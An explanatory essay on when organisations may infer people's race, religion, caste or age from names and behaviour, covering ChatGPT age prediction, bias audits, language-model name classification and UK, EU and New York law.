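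The pages also contain no information about which adults are most at risk. Based on the signals, these probably include adults who use ChatGPT for similar topics and at similar hours to teenagers. A teacher who plans homework on it every afternoon might be one example.

Adults can correct the mistake by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some cases, both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. But verification isn't available for every account, according to the help page. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who object to handing over more personal information because a chatbot has misjudged their age.

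Age is a better candidate for this kind of inference than race because users can prove their age with documents and the purpose is to protect the people identified. The benefit still depends on how well the protections work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which drew on more than 4,000 test prompts, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s in October. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play as promised, but parents' accounts received no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts.

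If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the error is less likely to be corrected. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that only the teenager can verify their age, not a parent. Many teenagers would have little reason to do so, because verifying would bring the restrictions back.

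## When is it acceptable to infer a person's race instead of asking?

Inferring race is easiest to justify when the aim is to measure a racial disparity across many people, asking them won't work, and nobody keeps the individual inferences. It is harder to justify adding an inferred label to someone's record, and hardest to justify treating someone worse because of it. Laws differ widely on when inference is allowed. A US car lender generally may not ask for a borrower's race but may infer it, whereas New York does not let employers infer race when they audit their hiring software, though they may ask for it.

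### The case for inferring

Kallus and colleagues argue that a lending or hiring algorithm can turn down one group more often than another even if it isn't given anyone's race. How big a gap is acceptable depends on the law and the setting, but the gap has to be measured before anyone can judge it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, similarly describes detecting and correcting bias as "a substantial public interest".

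The best reply is the same paper's finding that a proxy usually can't determine the exact size of the gap. That is a good reason to publish a range instead of a single figure, but a weaker reason not to estimate the gap at all, because then the only evidence is the company's own assurance.

Another argument for inferring race is that asking often fails. Sometimes the law forbids it, and sometimes the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose 800 White and 200 Black people apply for jobs, and the employer hires 30% of the White applicants and 20% of the Black ones. It then emails everyone a survey about race. Among both White and Black applicants, 80% of those hired reply. Among those rejected, 80% of the White applicants reply but only half of the Black applicants do. The hiring rate among those who reply is 30% for White applicants and almost 29% for Black applicants, so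 the 10-point gap appears to be only about 1.4 points.

Supporters also argue, mostly correctly, that totals expose no one. But the software calculates a probability for each person before it produces the total. A file of names with those probabilities would give someone what they need to target a group, so the analyst has to delete the file or never save it.

These arguments support inferring race for measurement, but little beyond that. Calculating a hiring gap doesn't require writing "Black" in a candidate's file. When a guess is used to label people or treat them differently, it makes more sense to ask what happens to someone if the guess is wrong, and whether that person can correct it. A borrower who is wrongly sent a letter asking them to confirm their race before they get compensation loses a minute. Someone who gets a worse price because of a guess will probably never find out why.

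### The case against

One objection to inferring race is that it overrides what people say about themselves. This objection is strong when each person is given a label, but weak when the estimates are only used to compute a total, with each person counted fractionally in several groups and nobody looking at individual entries. A person's own answer can also be the wrong thing to measure if a recruiter reacted to that person's surname.

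A second objection is that people haven't consented to the inference. They give a bank or an employer their name to get a loan or a job, and don't expect the company to work out their ethnicity or religion from it. The usual reply is that anyone who reads a name can make the same guess, but software can record a guess for each of a million names, which no human reader does. A company can meet part of this objection by telling people that it makes such estimates and why.

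The errors are also unfair because they fall more heavily on some people than others. Dasanaike warns that language models might disadvantage people with atypical names, such as multiracial or culturally assimilated people. They might also disadvantage adoptees and women who took a husband's surname. This matters even when no one sees the labels, because a method that always misses the same people can't show how an employer treats them. Surveys miss people too, but anyone who wants to be counted correctly can fill in the form.

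The most serious worry is that someone could use the same tool to target people. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2024), audited AI hiring tools and found that some let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.

Poor accuracy gives little protection against people using these methods to discriminate. In the CFPB's mortgage test, labels assigned at the 50% threshold correctly identified only 60% of Black applicants, which is low enough to distort an audit. A landlord with similar applicants who turned away everyone labelled Black would still shut out most of the Black applicants, and might not care about the White people he rejected by mistake. But banning proxies in audits would only make him harder to catch, since he could still use them himself.

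### New York's ban

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), states that employers can't use imputed or inferred data in the audit. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law* that other areas of US employment law treat inferred data differently.

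An employer that has too few answers from its own applicants can draw on data from other employers that use the same tool, but those employers may hire for completely different jobs. It can also use "test data". DCWP's only requirement for test data is that the published summary must explain where it came from. An auditor could make up CVs and use names to signal race, which would again make names a proxy for race.

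The rules require employers to publish how many people fall into an unknown category, which shows how much data is missing. But the auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which will often exclude Native Americans. The law also doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The ban keeps employers from storing guesses about applicants' race for the audit. But it also means that some audits will use data from other employers' applicants or invented applicants. When few of an employer's applicants report their race, estimates with a realistic margin of error might be more informative.

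### British and European data-protection law

Under UK law, a company needs specific legal grounds to infer a customer's ethnicity or religion from their name. It can keep the name without treating it as sensitive. But according to the ICO's *What is special category data?*, a company that intends to make such an inference, or to treat the person differently because of one, is processing "special category data", the legal term for sensitive information such as race, religion and health.

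The rule applies regardless of how confident the company is in its guess. That seems right, since otherwise a company could escape it by using a worse method.

The regulator applied these principles to hiring software. Some providers were guessing candidates' ethnicity to check their own tools for bias. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report* says they usually guessed from the name, sometimes from other parts of the application, and added the guess to the information they already held about the person. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* concludes that such guesses aren't accurate enough to monitor bias well. Providers also often lacked a lawful basis for making them, and candidates often didn't know. The ICO told the providers to ask candidates instead.

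The providers had good intentions, but they were labelling individuals when they only needed totals. They might have measured the gap better with calibrated probabilities. Still, they would have had to ask some candidates their race to check the calibration.

The EU's Court of Justice has gone further than the ICO. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes its ruling that publishing the name of someone's partner online involves sensitive data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation. The restrictions on sensitive data cover any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* describes a similar ruling on Meta's use of browsing data, including visits to religious websites.

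Read literally, the court's test would cover almost any list of surnames, even if no one plans to infer anything from it. The ICO's test is easier to comply with, because every business keeps names, but the court's test protects people better if a list reaches someone who would misuse it.

### The EU AI Act

A European company that wants to check its software for racial bias therefore needs data that the law discourages it from holding. The AI Act originally addressed this conflict between non-discrimination law and data-protection law by allowing providers of "high-risk" systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses this provision.

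The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new article and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, a company must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- Only authorised people can see the sensitive data, and other parties get no access.
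- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

In January 2026, while the EU was still debating the change, its data-protection authorities recommended that such uses be strictly necessary and narrow in scope, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

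The article doesn't distinguish between a person's own answer and a guess. Both can count as sensitive data, so a company could presumably use either. But general data-protection law also requires data to be accurate, which favours asking.

The permission already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. Companies may therefore test hiring tools with sensitive data for well over a year before the act requires them to look for bias. The article doesn't require companies to test systems that aren't high-risk.

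The act is much stricter about faces and voices. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinions or certain other traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the example of a system that claims to infer race from someone's voice. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully obtained biometric datasets, for instance to stop a recruitment algorithm from disadvantaging an ethnic group.

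The ban doesn't cover a system that makes the same guess from a name, because a name isn't biometric data. The distinction is defensible because a camera can capture a stranger's face without their knowledge, while people usually give their names themselves. But a wrong or hostile guess does the person just as much harm when it is based on a name.

### Asking, linking and using a third party

A voluntary survey is the simplest alternative and costs little, but its results are reliable only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. In the job example, the gap nearly vanished because rejected Black applicants ignored a survey that arrived after the decision. An employer can avoid this problem by asking everyone at the application stage, though some people will still distrust the question.

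The ICO describes a provider of game-based job assessments that handles this fairly well. The provider sends candidates an optional survey after the assessment and attaches their answers to an anonymous profile. It puts the profiles of people who don't answer into a separate dataset, which it uses to further check the tool's accuracy and bias. That check can show whether the tool behaves differently for people who don't answer, but not what race they are.

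Record linkage can make it unnecessary to survey people or infer their race. Companies need proxies because the outcome they are studying is in one dataset and race is in another, with no shared identifier. If someone can match the two datasets, the analysis can use the race that people reported themselves.

Matching can work well even without an ID number. Dasanaike searched a list of a million voters for 2,000 North Carolina voters who had moved between 2023 and 2025, using only their names and birth years. Four matching programs each found 94% to 97% of them. In a second test, a fifth of the voters weren't in the list, and the programs wrongly matched 1% to 9% of those absent voters to someone else. A woman who had also changed her surname would be much harder to find, so linkage shares one of BISG's weaknesses.

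Linkage is also more intrusive than a guess, because a correct match reveals what the person put on a form. It is safer for a statistical agency to do the matching and return only totals for each group, perhaps with small random changes like those in the census. This requires legal authority, staff and time, and any random changes make the figures for small groups less reliable. The totals also represent the whole population only if the people who don't match are like those who do.

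A third party could instead collect the data itself and run the audit, so that the employer or lender never sees anyone's race. The British government's report *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* discusses such intermediaries but reports no known examples in the UK. It suggests that demand is unclear and that the risks of handling the data may deter companies from being the first to try. People would also have to trust an organisation they had never dealt with. In the EU, the rule against giving other parties access to the data could be an obstacle, depending on how the intermediary gets it.

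### Correcting a large estimate with a small survey

The most promising option is often to combine a proxy with a small survey. Suppose an insurer estimates race for 100,000 customers and asks a random 2,000 of them to report it. It then calculates the gap in monthly premiums in three ways:

- **A** uses estimated race for all 100,000 customers.
- **B** uses estimated race for the 2,000.
- **C** uses the 2,000 customers' own answers.

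The corrected gap is A + (C − B). If A is $3.40, B is $3.60 and C is $2.80, the proxy overstates the gap by about $0.80, and the corrected figure is $2.60.

The insurer could just use C, but with only 2,000 people, C may be off by chance. B contains some of the same chance error because it covers the same people, so subtracting one from the other removes part of it. Say that B and C are each typically off by $0.50, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The typical error of C − B is then

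$0.50 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = $0.32

The insurer would have to survey about 5,000 people to get the same precision from answers alone. If the proxy were poor, with a correlation below 0.5, this simple correction would be less precise than C alone.

The method assumes that the 2,000 are a random sample and that nearly all of them answer. Otherwise, the bias from non-response returns. A group that makes up 1% of customers would also contribute only about 20 people, so the insurer can send the question to more people whom the proxy places in that group and adjust the calculation for the oversampling. The insurer uses the inferred label only to choose whom to ask, then replaces it with the person's own answer.

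Even car lenders could try this, under Regulation B's exception for lenders that are testing their own compliance.

### When a prompt is enough

BISG works only for a few broad racial groups in countries with the official tables it needs, whereas a language model can also sort names by religion, sect or caste using only a prompt.

This strengthens the case for inferring in some places. An Indian employer that wants to know whether it rejects too many Dalit applicants has no surname table to use. But the results are also hardest to check in these places. In Dasanaike's tests, Gemini often gave village council heads in Rajasthan the wrong caste category, and this is known only because their categories were on record. Dasanaike recommends testing a model on a small labelled sample before using it widely, so even this method works best when some people have been asked their category.

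The danger also grows, because a landlord who doesn't want Dalit tenants can use the same prompt as the employer. Models do best on groups with distinctive names, such as Lebanon's Armenian Orthodox, so an audit would be most reliable for the people who are easiest to single out. When the prompt asks about religion, a name usually points to the faith of someone's family, and the person may have left that faith.

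Model providers can refuse such requests, but this would stop only some users. Dasanaike trained a very small open model on about 1,200 names labelled by Gemini, which raised its accuracy on US voters from 7% to 76%. Gemini's accuracy was 83%. The trained model is public and can run on a user's own machine, where no provider can see how it is used.

A well-intentioned researcher can better protect people's privacy with a local model, because a commercial model requires sending their names to another company. Dasanaike advises first checking that data agreements allow such sharing. In the EU, the condition that other parties get no access to the data could rule out using a commercial model for bias testing.

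AI agents can search the web for evidence of a person's race instead of relying on the name alone. Dasanaike used one to check Gemini's guesses about 108 local officials. It found a reported race for 105 of them, which matched Gemini's guess in 103 cases. The search also revealed four errors in the original dataset and cost at most a few dollars. This is a reasonable way to check data about public figures. Using it on ordinary job applicants would be far more invasive than looking up a surname, because it would mean searching their online lives for signs of their race.

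The British test also works poorly for language models, because it depends on what an organisation intends. Someone who asks a model to sort names by religion clearly intends an inference. But if a chatbot's salary advice changes with the user's name, its developer may not have intended it to infer anything from the name or to treat users differently. The EU court's test depends on what could be inferred from the data, so it would be easier to apply when no one asked for the inference.
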